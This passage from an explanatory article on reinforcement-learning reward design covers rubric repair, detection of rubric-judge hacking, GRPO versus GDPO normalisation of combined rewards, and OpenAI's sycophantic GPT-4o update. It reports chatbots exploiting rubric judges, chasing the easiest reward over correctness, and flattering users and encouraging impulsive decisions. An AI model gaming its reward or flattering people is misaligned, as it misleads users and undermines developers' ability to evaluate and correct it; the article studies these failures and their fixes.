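Dai and colleagues used the exploits to repair the rubrics before training. They added a new criterion only if it favoured the honest answer over the useless one, and allowed at most two rounds of repair per task. The complete method raised a 9-billion-parameter chatbot's score on HealthBench Professional by 10.9 points more than training on the unrepaired tasks did. Most of that gain came from the parts of the method that adjusted the tasks and rubrics to the chatbot's progress. Adding the attacks and repairs to those parts contributed 2.7 points.

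Simpler repairs exist too. In *OPD Before RL*, a judge has to quote the passage that satisfies a criterion, and a second round of scoring gives no credit for unsupported claims of correctness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training. It also sensibly suggests testing for hacking by regularly scoring the chatbot with a stronger judge from another company. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall.

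Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require the stronger judge, which is expensive. They let the chatbot see the rubric while writing answers, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training.

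Length penalties are a common but crude fix. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with a rubric judge included a penalty that rises linearly from 0 at 4,096 tokens to 0.5 at 8,192. An answer of 5,000 tokens loses only 0.11, and a repetitive answer of 4,000 tokens loses nothing.

### What happens when rewards are added together

Combining rewards creates problems that a single reward doesn't have, even if each reward is accurate. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short enough, and the chatbot writes two answers to each question. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what GRPO does with the totals when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread:

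| Totals for the two answers | Ordinary GRPO | Subtract the mean only | Normalise each reward first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(The values are ±0.71 and not ±1 because the paper uses the sample standard deviation.)

Under ordinary GRPO, an answer that passes both checks is reinforced no more strongly than one that passes a single check. Training still pushes in the right direction in both cases, but it loses information about how much better the answer was. GDPO, the method in the last column, keeps this information by normalising each reward separately before adding them up.

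In the last row, one answer may be correct but too long and the other wrong but short, and few developers would consider them equally good. Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO can preserve such differences, and give an example in which two answers pass only the first check and a third passes only the second. But the two normalised rewards in that example are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally. The developer still has to decide that correctness counts for more.

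In a test on calling software tools, a small model followed the required format 76.3% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO, but 0% with the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, which Gulhane and Indurthi use. Correctness rewards there ranged from −3 to 3 and format rewards from 0 to 1, so the larger reward probably outweighed the smaller one. Gulhane and Indurthi's scores improved when they added a format term, so the failure isn't inevitable. But their formula also adds a reward-model score to hand-written terms without putting them on a common scale.

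### Easy rewards come first

A chatbot in training also tends to maximise whichever reward is easiest. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. Similarly, when Qian and colleagues trained a judge, its format score stopped improving after about 50 steps while its verdicts were still getting better, so they adjusted the reward weights during training.

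Lowering the weight of the easy reward is the obvious fix, but it didn't work well. With the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length weight to half barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. Only a cut to a quarter had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
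|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate length reward, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate length reward, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward for correct answers only, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length reward for correct answers only, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the original model. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, but the order of the methods fits the explanation. A wrong answer no longer gets any reward for being short. The condition puts correctness ahead of brevity, which a weighted sum of two separate rewards does only if the weights are far enough apart.

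### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of combined rewards was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users found that the updated model flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

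OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

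Giving an added score more weight can let it override the primary signal, even if the primary signal is as accurate as before. In an invented example, an honest answer gets 1.0 from the primary signal and 0.2 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.92 to 0.45. If they have half, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

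OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the user ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about that signal than it may seem. It still counts against the idea that adding more rewards is safer by default. User ratings captured something the other signals missed, as intended, but they also introduced a preference for agreement.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Thumbs-up ratings had helped cause the sycophancy, so A/B tests based partly on those ratings were poorly suited to catching it.

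### Is a single learned score still standard practice?

Using a single-signal reward model as the only reward throughout training no longer appears to be standard at the leading developers. In a 2025 account, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with "reward signals from a variety of sources". When choosing these signals, it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written specification, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the signals' relative weights shape the final behaviour, but it gives neither the weights nor a list of the signals. The phrase "primary reward signal" suggests that one of them still dominated.

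The recipes for DeepSeek R1 and Olmo 3 likewise combine preference training with verifiable rewards. Kimi K3's developers merged specialist models, so some of the separation between tasks happens in the training process instead of the reward. Rubicon-Preview, a model that anyone can download, was trained with rubrics.

Some papers, such as that of Jia and colleagues, still make the single score sound normal. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers almost universally train models on example answers and then with RLHF. Such statements don't contradict the developers' accounts, because they concern only the preference stage.

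The newer systems also still use single scores. When a router sends an essay or a request for advice to a reward model, that model's score may be the only judgement of quality. Rubrics replace the learned standard with a written one, but a single language model often applies it, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that cheap, weak judges remain a common choice. According to Liu and colleagues, most projects with several rewards add them up and apply GRPO to the total.
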